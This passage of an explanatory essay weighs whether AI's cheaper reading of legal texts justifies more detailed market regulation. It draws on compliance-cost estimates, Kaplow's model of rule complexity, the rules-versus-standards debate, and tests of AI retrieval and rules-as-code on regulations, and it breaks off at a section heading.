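# Can AI make detailed regulation of markets workable?

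## What do detailed rules cost, and who pays?

Governments regulate markets by setting what firms may sell, how they must make it and what they must report. The usual objection to detailed regulation is that long rulebooks are expensive to write, read, follow and enforce. AI could lower these costs because it can now work through long legal texts cheaply. Some legal scholars conclude that more extensive economic regulation is becoming practical.

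How much AI can reduce the cost of regulation depends on the kind of cost. By making documents cheaper to read, it helps a good deal when a firm must file a form, but hardly at all when the firm must rebuild a factory.

### Why rulebooks get long

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A *rule* is a legal requirement whose content the lawmaker fixes in advance, such as a speed limit of 90 km/h. A *standard* is one whose content someone decides when applying it, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Rules take more words. To turn "reasonable care" into rules, a lawmaker needs separate entries for motorways, school streets, fog, lorries and trailers, and will still miss some situations.

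Governments put up with the length because detail makes rules easier to plan around, reduces disputes and closes gaps. A haulage company can plan its delivery times around a limit of 90 km/h but not around a "reasonable" speed. A camera reading settles most speeding cases, while a charge of careless driving calls for witnesses. If a tax law covers wages and employers start paying their staff in company cars, the legislature adds a provision on cars, and a few years later another on cheap loans.

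Provisions then tend to stay. In *Unsnarling the Red Tape*, Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues (2026) compare the build-up to technical debt in software, where each patch solves a local problem and hardly anyone goes back to remove what is no longer needed. They also blame lopsided incentives. An agency that permits something harmful is publicly blamed, while the harm from a delayed project or an abandoned product is spread thinly over people who may never notice it. A Stanford University team gave a small example in The Washington Post's *America Has 3 Billion Words of Legal Code Riddled with ‘Policy Sludge’* (2026). The Federal Reserve still sends Congress a yearly report on a $1 coin whose production for circulation ended in 2011, and each year it asks unsuccessfully to stop.

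Neglect only partly explains the amount of law, though. *Scaling laws*, a study of legal codes in US localities, found that places with more people have more law. The exponent for cities is about 0.2, so a city with twice the population has roughly 15% more legal text. The study's explanation is that more people have more dealings with one another that need regulating.

*A Century of Evolution in the Complexity of the United States Legal Code* (Jeong, Holehouse and colleagues, 2025) provides the longest measured series on the growth of legal text. It reconstructs the US Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, from 1926 to 2023. The total word count rose steadily over that period. The part on public health and welfare, once small and loosely connected to the rest, became one of the largest and most interconnected (Santa Fe Institute, *New dataset reveals how US law has grown more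 complex*). About 54% of the words in the series are headers, historical notes and revision records, so it overstates how much law there is to obey. *US Code growth 1991-2025* (Mantzaris and Fošner, 2025) counts only the law in force, which grew from roughly 15 million words in 1993 to 24.4 million in 2025.

Regulations, which agencies write under powers that Congress gives them, make up more of US federal law than statutes do and contain most of the detail. *Measuring Law Over Time* (Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues, 2021) reports that federal regulations grew from 43.9 million to 84.3 million words between 1998 and 2019, a rise of 92%, while statutes grew by 41%. Cross-references within the regulations grew by 159%. That may be a worse problem for readers than the added length, because every cross-reference is another section they have to read to understand the first.

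### Four kinds of cost

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) surveys the costs of regulation, with examples of administrative costs, substantive costs, opportunity costs and the government's own costs. Several of the figures it cites look different in the original sources.

*Administrative cost* is what a firm spends on reading rules, keeping records, reporting and proving that it complies. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang (2022) estimated that the average US firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on regulatory tasks between 2002 and 2014. They scored 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, combined these into a score for each occupation, and applied the occupation scores to wage records from about 1.2 million workplaces. A later version by Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) adds a broader measure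 that includes tax compliance, which gives 3.33%. The labour cost was as much as $239 billion in 2014, or $289 billion with equipment.

These numbers are the best available, but they are rough. The method counts environmental technicians and nurse practitioners as well as people who fill in forms, so it includes some of the cost of doing what the rules require as well as the cost of paperwork. It misses outside lawyers and consultants, who make up 2.8% of compliance spending in a survey of the financial sector and 8.7% in one of manufacturing. Other totals differ widely. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, an article about the three-author version, mentions scholars who put the annual cost to US business at $700 billion and a White House office that puts it closer to $300 billion.

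On the narrow measure, compliance costs rose only from 1.48% of wages in 2002 to 1.58% in 2014, according to a chart in *Tracking the Cost of Complying with Government Regulation*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. (This series runs a little above the 1.34% average across firms.) Federal regulations grew faster, by about 3% a year over the longer period that Coupette and colleagues studied. Page counts are therefore a poor guide to what firms spend on compliance.

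*Substantive cost* is what a firm spends on changing its products or conduct to meet a rule. Nuclear power is the standard example, because quality requirements make even ordinary materials more expensive. O'Keefe and Frazier put this "nuclear premium" at 23% of the cost of concrete and 41% of the cost of steel, citing *A Review of Light Water Reactor Costs and Cost Drivers* (Dawson and Sabharwall, 2017), a report for the US Department of Energy. As worded, these are shares of the final cost, so nuclear-grade concrete would cost about 30% more than the ordinary kind, and steel about 70% more. The journalist Matthew Wald cites a 2007 report with a wider gap for concrete, $421 a cubic metre for nuclear-grade against $281 for ordinary.

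Some of that money buys a different material. Wald explains that the mix has to be more precise so that it will not crack as it sets, and that the steel reinforcement is far denser and tedious to inspect. Some of it pays for quality assurance, which includes a good deal of record-keeping, so the premium includes both administrative and substantive costs. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues found that the cost of reactor containment buildings had more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety regulation accounted for only part of the increase.

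*Opportunity cost* is what firms and their customers forgo because money went into compliance or a product never reached the market. No one is billed for it, so researchers have to infer it. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tried to estimate it for the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's law on personal data, which took effect in May 2018. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left, which they attribute to the law, and half as many new apps arrived in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the app market, they estimate that the law lowers consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by about a third in the long run.

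Kollnig and Binns, in a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), objected that the study has no control group of comparable apps that the law didn't affect. Without one, it is hard to separate the law's effect from other changes in the Play Store, and they think the study probably overestimates the exits. That seems right, so "a third" looks more like an upper limit than an estimate. The law also had a benefit, since it made apps less intrusive, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*.

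*The government's own costs* are those of writing requirements, checking on firms and going to court. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of the environmental impact statement, a study that US federal agencies must prepare before "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". They write that these statements took 1,675 days on average, citing *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO took the figure from a professional association, which had calculated it for the 197 statements that agencies finished in 2012. It was the highest average the association had recorded since 1997.

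A few very slow cases raise such an average. The median for statements finished in 2010–18 was 3.2 years, compared with the 2012 average of 4.6 years, and by 2024 it had fallen to 2.2 years, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). Congress set a legal deadline in 2023, and the Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA insights* (2026) gives the current limits as two years, or three for extraordinarily complex actions. The measured times also include delays caused by lack of funding or neighbours' objections.

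Most of the agencies GAO looked at do not track what impact statements cost. The Department of Energy records what it pays contractors, and the median in 2003–12 was $1.4 million per statement, with one at $85 million. Sometimes the company that wants the permit pays for the analysis instead, so the government does not bear the whole cost. Impact statements make up less than 1% of federal environmental reviews, and officials told GAO that the process catches design problems while they are still cheap to fix.

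This is an odd example to use in a debate about detailed rules, because the duty to study "significant" effects is a standard rather than a detailed rule. Agencies probably write such long statements partly because nobody can tell them in advance how much study is enough, and opponents can sue if they think it was too little.

### Mid-sized firms pay the largest share

In the published version of their paper, Trebbi and Zhang report that medium-sized firms spend the largest share of wages on compliance. The share at firms with around 500 employees is about 47% greater than at the smallest firms and 18% greater than at the largest. This differs from the common belief, which Chaudhri and colleagues repeat, that regulation burdens the smallest firms most because they spread fixed costs, such as learning the requirements, over fewer sales.

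Exemptions explain much of the rise. Many US requirements apply only above a certain size, so a growing firm becomes subject to more of them. Past 500 employees, economies of scale outweigh this effect, and large firms give the work to specialists who do it for the whole company. Trebbi and colleagues found no evidence that differences in how inspectors treat firms of different sizes contribute to the pattern. The hump remains after controlling for industry and state. It also appears in 14 million job advertisements, in which mid-sized employers ask for more compliance skills than small or large ones do for the same occupation.

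This evidence all concerns existing firms. The data do not isolate the one-off cost of learning the requirements, setting up compliance systems and getting to know the regulators, and that cost is heaviest for someone who has yet to open for business. So the familiar complaint could be true of start-ups but not of small firms in general.

### Does regulation cost a point of growth a year?

Chaudhri and colleagues open with an estimate that accumulated regulation lowers US growth "by nearly a full percentage point annually". They later cite the source, a 2020 study by Coffey and co-authors, and give a smaller figure of roughly 0.8 percentage points a year since 1980. By this estimate, the US economy would have been nearly 25% larger by 2012, a difference of about $4 trillion, if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level.

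That larger economy is an estimate from a growth model in which regulation does harm mainly by distorting investment. The estimate can be no more reliable than the model's measure of regulation, which comes from RegData, a dataset that counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations. Patrick McLaughlin, who helped create RegData, co-wrote both the 2020 study and the 2026 report. Such a count gives a ban on a dangerous chemical the same weight as an instruction about the layout of a form. GDP also leaves out much of what regulation is for, such as preventing illness. Chaudhri and colleagues themselves warn against reading the findings as a case against regulation as such.

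If the $4 trillion estimate is roughly right, it is a problem for the argument about AI, because it is about fourteen times the $289 billion that Trebbi and colleagues found for labour and equipment. Most of the cost of regulation would lie in investments that firms never made, and using AI to fill in forms would recover little of it, unless the forms were what deterred the investment. If the estimate is much too high, the total cost of regulation is lower and administrative cost is a larger share of it.

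### Language models and AI agents

A *language model* is an AI system that can read, summarise, answer questions about and write text. Developers train it to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. A user can give it a regulation, describe a product and ask which provisions apply. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps on a computer with little human direction. Typically it is a language model with access to tools such as a browser, a file store and email. For the same product, an agent could look up the current regulation, pull the test results from the company's records, fill in the form and submit it. It could not do physical work such as guarding a data centre, an example from O'Keefe and Frazier.

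Legal texts suit these systems because law is written down, most of it is public, and drafters arrange it in numbered chapters and sections that cite one another, so a program can follow the references. There is also far too much of it for people to read. In *Law Is Code* (2015), Li, Azar and colleagues described a body of law that "no single individual can fully comprehend". At 250 words a minute and forty hours a week, a person would need more than two and a half years to read the federal regulations of 2019 once. The Stanford team that found the coin report is using AI to search more than 3 billion words of federal, state and municipal law for other obsolete requirements. Reading that much at the same pace would take a person close to a century.

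## Why would cheaper reading justify more detailed rules?

If AI makes the existing rulebook cheaper to read, firms save money even if the law stays as it is. Advocates of more extensive regulation think governments should also respond by writing more detailed rules. Their reasoning comes from law and economics, mostly from work of the 1970s to the 1990s, which treats detail as a trade-off. More detailed laws fit individual cases better but cost more to write, learn and apply. On this view, lawmakers should add detail when those costs fall.

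### The price of detail

Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) was an early attempt to analyse legal precision as an economic choice. Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) adapted their scheme into four things that change when lawmakers make a law more precise: how many people comply, how often the law catches the wrong cases or misses the right ones, what it costs to write, and what it costs to apply. Diver advises lawmakers to keep adding rules as long as each new one brings more benefit than cost.

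Diver illustrates this with the retirement of airline pilots. A law could ground every pilot at sixty. That rule is easy to understand, but it would ground many healthy pilots and leave some unfit younger ones flying. The law could instead ban any pilot who poses an "unreasonable risk", which sounds closer to the goal, but people would disagree about who that is. Or it could set out tables of every disqualifying combination of factors such as age, experience, blood pressure and eyesight. The tables might separate safe pilots from dangerous ones quite well, but they would be very hard to use. Diver thought it hopeless to look for a version without such trade-offs. AI would mainly make the tables easier to use, because a computer can look up a combination instantly, though someone must still measure the pilot's blood pressure first.

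Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, built a formal model of the trade-off. In Kaplow (1995), *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, detail allows better control of behaviour because the law can treat acts with different consequences differently. It also costs people more to understand and courts more to apply, and some people never learn it. A much simplified version is:

*T*(*n*) = *D*(*n*) + *F* × *c* × *n* + *M*(*n*)

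- *n* is the number of provisions in the rulebook.
- *T*(*n*) is the rulebook's total cost to society.
- *D*(*n*) is the government's cost of drafting it.
- *F* is the number of firms that must follow it.
- *c* is what one firm pays to read and apply one provision.
- *M*(*n*) is the cost of harm and misfit: the harm that still occurs, plus what firms spend or give up in changing their conduct.

This leaves out enforcement, which Kaplow includes. The lawmaker looks for the *n* that minimizes *T*. Adding a provision is worthwhile if it lowers *M* by more than the total cost of drafting it and having every firm read it. When *c* falls, more provisions pass that test.

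Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 firms and can issue either 10 provisions or 100. Each provision costs a firm $500 to read and apply, until AI cuts this to $50.

| | 10 provisions | 100 provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | $1m | $10m |
| Harm and misfit | $40m | $15m |
| Reading at $500 a provision | $5m | $50m |
| Total at $500 | $46m | $75m |
| Reading at $50 a provision | $0.5m | $5m |
| Total at $50 | $41.5m | $30m |

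The long rulebook lowers harm and misfit by $25 million and costs $9 million more to draft, which leaves $16 million to pay for 1,000 firms to read 90 extra provisions each. It breaks even when a firm spends about $178 to read each provision. At $500 per provision, the short rulebook is better by $29 million. If the cost falls to $50 with nothing else changed, the long one is better by $11.5 million.

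If AI only halved the cost of reading, to $250, the short rulebook would still have the lower total cost, at $43.5 million compared with $50 million. The argument therefore requires a much larger fall in cost, and all of *c* has to fall, including the cost of applying a provision to the firm's own business.

### Who bothers to learn the rules

Unlike the firms in the example, real firms don't read every provision, and Kaplow's model allows for this. Kaplow (1997) explains in *General Characteristics of Rules*, a survey of the field, that people study the law only when the answer might change what they do. Firms with a moderate amount to gain from an activity read the rules, while those with little to gain drop the activity without looking anything up and those with a great deal to gain go ahead regardless.

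The same reasoning works in symbols. Suppose an activity is worth *b* to a firm. The activity may be mild and cause harm *h*, or severe and cause harm *H*, and the firm will pay a penalty equal to the harm. The chance that it is severe is *p*. Finding out which it is costs *k*. Studying pays if *k* is smaller than both of these amounts:

- (1 − *p*) × (*b* − *h*), the expected profit that the firm would miss by staying out of a mild activity
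- *p* × (*H* − *b*), the expected loss that the firm would suffer by going ahead with a severe one

Suppose the mild harm is $2,000, the severe harm is $10,000, and the two are equally likely. If studying the rules to find out which applies costs $1,000, only firms that value the activity at between $4,000 and $8,000 will do so. At $100, the range widens to between $2,200 and $9,800. Cheaper reading therefore saves money for firms that already read the rules and leads some firms that used to guess to read them too.

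Kaplow finds that firms study the law exactly as much as is best for society in the simplest case, where a firm pays for all the harm it causes and courts make no predictable errors. Firms may study too much or too little if courts make such errors or if firms are liable only for negligence.

All this makes compliance spending hard to interpret. It may be low because hardly anyone reads the rules, in which case drafting them was a waste, or high because many firms face decisions that depend on the details. Kaplow gives the example of complicated rules on routes for hazardous cargo. Most drivers never carry any and can ignore the rules, while the hauliers who carry it every week learn them. On this view, the $289 billion a year that Trebbi and colleagues found for US firms is not by itself evidence that rules are too detailed.

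But Kaplow's cost of learning includes more than reading. A factory may have to test its waste water before it can tell which provision applies. In the regulator's choice above, the $500 per provision might consist of $300 for reading and $200 for tests. Even if AI made reading free, the remaining $200 would be above the break-even price. The short rulebook would still be cheaper, costing $43 million compared with $45 million for the detailed one.

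Detailed rules can also create work that doesn't change how anyone behaves. Under much environmental and tax law, firms report on themselves, and Kaplow points out that finer distinctions lead some of them to collect information only to fill in the report correctly. AI could make that work cheaper without making it more useful. And if two kinds of act are hard for the state to tell apart, it has to pay to distinguish them in case after case, even when the firm would have behaved the same way anyway.

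### Detail in advance or afterwards

Even if the law should be more detailed, the detail doesn't necessarily belong in a rulebook. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. For example, a judge applying a standard can weigh thirty facts, while a rule can set a single speed limit for all roads.

Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to do the research first. Standards cost more to use, because every firm has to predict what a court will decide and every court has to work it out. The better choice depends on how often the situation comes up. In an example from Kaplow's survey, many small dry cleaners throw away the same fluids, so it makes sense for a regulator to study the fluids once and publish the permitted disposal methods. For a substance that hardly anyone handles, the study may cost more than it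 saves. Diver's research on fines fits this pattern. Of four federal agencies, the one responsible for mine safety had the most cases and the clearest penalty rules.

Let *W* be the extra cost of writing a rule instead of a standard, *A* the extra cost of applying a standard instead of a rule each time, and *q* the number of times the situation arises. The rule is cheaper if *q* × *A* is greater than *W*. If *W* is $1 million and *A* is $1,000, the situation has to arise more than 1,000 times.

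Now suppose AI makes all legal work ten times cheaper. *W* falls to $100,000 and *A* to $100, so the threshold is still 1,000. AI strengthens the case for rules over standards only if it lowers the cost of writing rules by a larger proportion than the cost of predicting and deciding cases under standards.

Making law easier to read might instead justify less detailed rules. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that better legal search will make broad standards more attractive. Montana once replaced its numerical speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. A good deal of litigation followed, and the state's Supreme Court struck the law down because drivers could not tell what it required. The essay describes a hypothetical app that predicts what speed a court would call reasonable, given the road, the weather and the time of day. Drivers would know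 what the law required, and the legislature would not have to set a separate speed limit for every kind of weather.

That is a serious rival to the case for longer rulebooks, since both start from the same fall in costs. It works best where courts have already decided many similar cases. An app for Montana's drivers could learn from years of litigation, but a firm launching a new kind of financial product would have few past cases on which to base a prediction. Kaplow similarly objects that leaving questions to precedent can deny people guidance for decades until a suitable case arrives, when a regulator could often have answered sooner by commissioning a study. There is still a good argument, therefore, for working out the details in advance in fast-changing markets.

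### Microdirectives

In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2015) predict that machines will make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. A legislature would enact a broad goal, and software would turn it into what they call "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". Each command is a *microdirective*, an instruction for one specific situation.

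In road traffic, the legislature might decide how much delay it will accept to prevent a death. A model trained on crash records would then estimate the danger at each speed for a given vehicle, road and hour, and a screen in the lorry would show the driver a speed, such as 74 km/h. The driver would only have to follow that command and would never see the millions of others in the catalogue.

In the model's terms, *n* becomes enormous while the costs of drafting and reading each provision fall to almost nothing. The law fits each case as a good standard would, and the driver gets a number as clear as any rule. By Kaplow's definition a microdirective is a rule, because its content is settled before the driver acts, so Casey and Niblett are forecasting extremely precise rules.

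Somebody has to give the AI its goal in numbers before it can start work. Diver, following Ehrlich and Posner, observes that agreement is harder to reach when a lawmaking body has many members with different values, so such bodies tend to prefer vague wording. Two legislators can both vote for "reasonable" speeds while disagreeing about how many minutes of delay a life is worth. AI makes the drafting easier, but it can't proceed until the legislators agree on a figure.

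Microdirectives also give up some of the predictability that makes rules useful. A haulage company cannot plan next month's deliveries around a speed limit that depends on next month's rain. The problem is worse for a factory that will stand for forty years, because the owner needs to know the emission limits before building it. A regulator could let firms lock in an answer early, but the law would then stop adapting to new conditions for those firms, which is what microdirectives are meant to do.

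The machine also needs plenty of evidence about outcomes. Car crashes are common enough to learn from, but banking crises are rare and each has its own causes. So the proposal looks plausible for brief, frequent acts that a sensor can measure, such as driving, but much less so for approving a medicine or supervising a bank. Whether people could understand or contest the commands is a separate question.

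### Will lawmakers stop at the right length?

In models like Kaplow's, cheaper reading cannot leave society worse off, because the lawmaker wants the lowest total cost. The lawmaker can leave the rulebook unchanged, so that firms save money, and will add provisions only if they lower the total further. Real lawmakers may have other goals, so the result may not hold in practice.

Suppose the regulator in the example sees how well 100 provisions work when each costs a firm $50 to read, and goes on to write 1,000. Reading them all now costs 1,000 firms × 1,000 provisions × $50, or $50 million, which is what firms would have paid to read the 100-provision rulebook before AI. The 900 new provisions can save at most the $15 million of harm and misfit that was left. Even if AI drafts them for nothing, the total cost is at least $50 million, compared with $46 million before AI, when the rulebook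 was short and reading was expensive.

Extra detail brings diminishing returns. Going from 10 provisions to 100 lowered harm and misfit by about $278,000 per added provision. Beyond 100, the average gain is at most about $17,000 per provision, while reading each one costs the firms a combined $50,000.

The amount of law may grow as reading it becomes cheaper. If reading becomes ten times cheaper and the rulebook grows tenfold, the compliance bill stays the same. Estimates that simply subtract AI's savings on each task from today's bill ignore this possibility. They assume a fixed amount of law, much as the lump of labour fallacy in economics assumes a fixed amount of work.

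It is uncertain how much regulation grows when text becomes cheaper to handle. As computers made documents easier to draft and search, US federal regulations nearly doubled in length, while the share of wages that firms spent on compliance rose only slightly. This is roughly what we would expect if the lower cost of handling text had allowed more regulation, but also if regulation had simply grown alongside the economy, so the figures are weak evidence for either explanation.

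Kaplow, citing Diver, suggests that regulators may care more about their own costs than about those of private parties. In the example, a regulator who ignored the firms' reading costs would put the long rulebook at $25 million, against $41 million for the alternative. The regulator would therefore choose it even when reading costs $500 a provision and the true total is $75 million. AI would then cut that total to $30 million without any change in the law, so cheaper reading does the most good where rulebooks are already too long.

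Such a regulator would have no reason to write more detailed rules just because firms can read them more cheaply, unless firms' complaints had been holding it back. But AI also makes rules cheaper to draft, which would give the regulator a reason to write more.

Legislators have reasons of their own to want detail. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, describe a study of US federal legislation enacted between 1993 and 2014. Significant laws passed under divided government, when the president's party does not control all of Congress, were 65% more complex than similar laws passed under unified government. The study's explanation is that a Congress that disagrees with the president does not trust the president's agencies, so it spells everything out to leave them less room to decide for themselves. Ideological polarisation also made laws more complex.

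The study behind the 65% figure measured how exactly a law lays out which branches, agencies and officials share the power to carry it out. A law can do this in great detail and still require little of businesses, so the figure does not mean that firms had 65% more to read. The finding does support the suspicion that lawmakers add detail for reasons unrelated to *M*, the harm and misfit that detail is supposed to reduce.

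Schneier and Sanders expect demand for detail to keep growing. Congress passes so few major laws that each bill looks like a rare chance to settle an issue, so legislators and lobbyists add many provisions to it. In 2024 the Supreme Court also overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Congress now has more reason to spell out the powers it wants an agency to have.

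Until now, staff shortages have limited how much detail legislators could write into laws. Research found that the US state legislatures with the fewest resources copied the most text from other states and from lobbyists' model bills. Schneier and Sanders think one AI tool could do roughly the work of several extra employees in an office, at far lower cost. It could draft passages on crop machinery and street lighting equally well, and keep track of thousands of pages at once. Legislatures can use such a tool without changing their procedures. In 2023, legislators in a Brazilian municipality passed a law without knowing that ChatGPT had written it.

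Growth in the number and detail of rules is not inevitable. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that Congress often prefers to be vague and leave the hard decisions, and the blame, to an agency. AI can also help clean up existing law. Ohio has used an AI tool since 2020 to revise its administrative law, and software can catch terms that a long bill uses inconsistently, a kind of error that ends up in court. Still, a provision is deleted only if a legislator or official wants it gone, and easier drafting helps everyone who wants to add one.

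More detailed rules can even weaken compliance if the state can't enforce them. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, model what firms learn when the state lets violations pass. If the state ignores breaches of a clear rule, firms can be fairly sure that it is too weak to act, and they can break the law to some extent without fear. If it does nothing under a vague standard, firms can't tell whether it is weak or finds the conduct acceptable, so some will keep complying. A government that replaced its standards with thousands of precise rules would lose this useful uncertainty, so it would need enough inspectors, or good enough software, to enforce the rules.

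### The case for simple rules

The argument so far depends on more detailed rules fitting real situations better. Supporters of simple rules doubt that they do, and if they are right, cheaper reading would not justify adding detail.

The legal scholar Richard Epstein makes the broadest case against complex rules. According to the Cato Institute's summary of his book *Simple Rules for a Complex World*, complexity shifts decisions to people who lack the necessary information and have interests of their own. Epstein would rely instead on six basic rules, including that people own themselves and may make contracts with one another. In *The Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, he adds that traditional rules of thumb often resolve private disputes better than administrative expertise does, because they demand less knowledge and leave less room for self-interest.

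Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England gave the argument a statistical form in *The Dog and the Frisbee*, a 2012 speech on bank regulation. A dog catches a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros argued that under real uncertainty, where nobody knows the odds, a crude rule like this can do better than an elaborate one. An elaborate rule has many settings that regulators have to estimate from past data, and with too little data, the estimates fit chance patterns. International bank rules set capital requirements by weighting each asset for its estimated risk, but Haldane and Madouros found that a plain ratio of capital to total assets was better at predicting which large banks would fail in the 2008 crisis.

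Even a simplified version of Diver's pilot tables would need more accident data than exist. Dividing eight of the measures, such as age, hours flown and eyesight, into just three levels each gives 6,561 combinations. Commercial airline accidents are so rare that almost all of those cells would contain none, and a regulator would be guessing whom to ground. The resulting table would be wrong even if an AI system read it perfectly. In the model, *M* would fall at first as provisions accumulated and then start to rise.

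*Simple rules for a complex regulatory world*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, applies Epstein's approach to finance. It argues that complexity encourages regulatory arbitrage, where firms rearrange their business to fall under a more lenient provision, and leads regulators to make mistakes that increase risk.

Kaplow replies to advocates of simple rules that the law should optimise the costs of precision rather than minimise them. The simplest environmental law, for example, would make every factory cut every pollutant by the same amount, however poisonous, and the simplest traffic law would set one speed limit for motorways and school streets. Kaplow also notes that taxpayers devise complicated schemes to get around simple rules, so a more complex tax law that blocked those schemes could lower total costs.

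The plain capital ratio treats a government bond and a speculative loan alike, so a bank holding the minimum capital can swap bonds for loans, earn more and take on more risk without breaking the rule. Basel III, the international standards adopted after the 2008 financial crisis, kept the risk weights and added a plain ratio as a backstop.

Cauble (2019) warns that lawmakers who equate short with simple may actually make the law more complex. Montana's duty to drive at a reasonable speed was shorter than a table of limits, but drivers could not work out what it required. Driesen, in an essay on Cass Sunstein's book *Simpler*, complains that writers use "simple" for so many virtues and "complex" for so many vices that the words no longer mean anything definite.

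Whether more detailed rules work better seems to depend on the market. Where regulators can observe many outcomes and the differences between cases are large and stable, as with common pollutants, extra provisions probably help the rules fit each case, and the effort of reading them is a real obstacle that AI could reduce. Where the harm is rare and firms keep changing what they do, as in banking, a lack of evidence limits how detailed the rules can usefully be long before the effort of reading them does.

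## How accurately can AI read and apply a rulebook?

In the regulator's example, the longer rulebook became the better choice because AI cut the cost of reading and applying a provision from $500 to $50. A firm saves that much only if it can act on the AI's answer without checking it. If a lawyer who charges $300 an hour spends half an hour checking each answer, the cost rises to $200 a provision. That is above the break-even price of about $178, so the short rulebook is cheaper again.

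Accuracy depends heavily on how firms use the AI. In an October 2026 test, leading models got at most 40% of a set of US tax returns fully right when they worked out the figures themselves without searching the web. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6, also wrote a program that got every return right. Tests of other compliance work found many mistakes, but most of those tests used models that are now well out of date.

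### Searching the text or turning it into code

Suppose a law on batteries contains these two sections, many pages apart:

> Section 3. A small firm is a firm with fewer than 50 employees, counting the employees of any company that controls it.
>
> Section 12. A firm must register each battery model before selling it, unless it is a small firm.

A firm with 30 employees, owned by a company with 400, wants to sell a new battery. Section 12 exempts small firms, but the definition in section 3 includes the owner's employees, so the firm has 430 and must register.

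One way to get that answer from AI is *retrieval*:

1. Software splits the rulebook into short passages.
2. It ranks the passages by how well they match the firm's question, using shared words, similar meaning or both.
3. It gives the best matches to a language model, along with the facts about the firm.
4. The model compares the facts with the conditions in the passages and writes an answer.

A search for "register a new battery" should find section 12 but may miss section 3, which mentions neither batteries nor registration. Without section 3, the model would use the everyday meaning of "small firm" and might tell the firm that it is exempt. Even if the search finds both sections, the model still has to interpret "controls", which the law doesn't define.

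The exception may also have its own exception. If section 40 required even small firms to register batteries for vehicles, nothing in section 12 would prompt a reader to look there. An AI agent can reduce such errors by opening every section that a passage depends on and searching for others on the same subject, but it can still stop looking too early.

The alternative is *code translation*, in which someone turns the provision into a program before any firm asks a question. This is the method behind *rules as code*, the publication or translation of legal rules in a form that a computer can execute. A programmer or a language model might write:

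```
small_firm = (own_employees + parent_employees) < 50
must_register = sells_batteries and not small_firm
```

With 30 and 400 as inputs, the program adds them, classifies the firm as not small and outputs that it must register. It gives the same answer every time, and anyone who doubts it can follow the calculation. Real laws have many exceptions, which ordinary programming languages handle awkwardly. Catala, a language that French researchers designed for legislation, lets the programmer write the general rule and each exception separately, much as a statute does. To add section 40, the programmer would attach an exception to the small-firm exemption and change nothing else.

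The main danger is that the programmer mistranslates the rule. If the programmer forgets to count the parent company's employees, the program still runs, but it wrongly exempts every small subsidiary. The word "controls" is still a problem, because the programmer has to pick a threshold, such as half the shares, that the legislature never chose. The facts also have to be entered as numbers and yes-or-no answers. A language model often has to extract these from a firm's records, which brings back some of the risk of misreading.

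One safeguard is to add a step that lawyers can follow. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?*, Zin and colleagues (2026) have a model draft if-then rules in ordinary language. They convert these into PROLEG, a programming language for legal reasoning, only after the rules are vetted.

### Finding the right passage

Financial rules are hard to search because many provisions use nearly the same words but apply to different firms. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deußer, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) tested search methods on the 13,705 passages in the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre. The best method placed the right passage among its top ten results 77% of the time, compared with 68% for simple word matching. In the other 23% of cases, the language model did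 not receive the right passage.

They used small models that a bank could run on its own computers, because banks often can't send confidential questions to an outside company. The results are therefore a fair guide to how well the models some banks can use perform, but a poor guide to the best models available.

Their study also casts doubt on a common automatic score for the written answers, which compares each answer with the retrieved passages. Vague answers score well because they contradict very little. One model scored 0.668 out of 1 with the passages. Without them, it cited nothing and misstated firms' obligations but still scored 0.657.

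Cross-references make the task harder. *ComplianceNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that finds gaps between a bank's internal policies and US, EU and international financial rules. The system uses a map of 12,847 provisions and the links between them. The source text supported its reasoning 97.1% of the time for provisions with no cross-references, but 84.6% of the time for those with three or more. This matters for the case for longer rulebooks because cross-references in US federal regulations have grown faster than the text.

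The system missed about 2.1 obligations per 100 pages. Guo and colleagues cut that to 0.7 by making the system more sensitive, but false alarms rose from 1.3 to 3.7 a day. Of the most serious gaps it missed, 35% involved duties that the text only implied and 29% required following a chain of references. The system used a small version of Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, so a current model would probably follow such chains better.

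A firm must also find evidence of what it has done. *CTRAG* (Roman, Rafferty and Devereux, 2026) gave models 45 company documents and 240 questions that expert analysts had already answered, such as whether the company assigns people to respond to security incidents. At first the models missed most of the failures that the analysts had found. After the researchers added worked examples and counted missing evidence as a failure, GPT-4, the best of the models, caught 85% of the failures, but 28% of the failures it reported were false alarms. The models were old, but part of the problem was how the software split up the documents. With 200-character passages, it found relevant evidence for only about 22% of the questions, although evidence existed for about 80%.

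### Judging whether a firm complies

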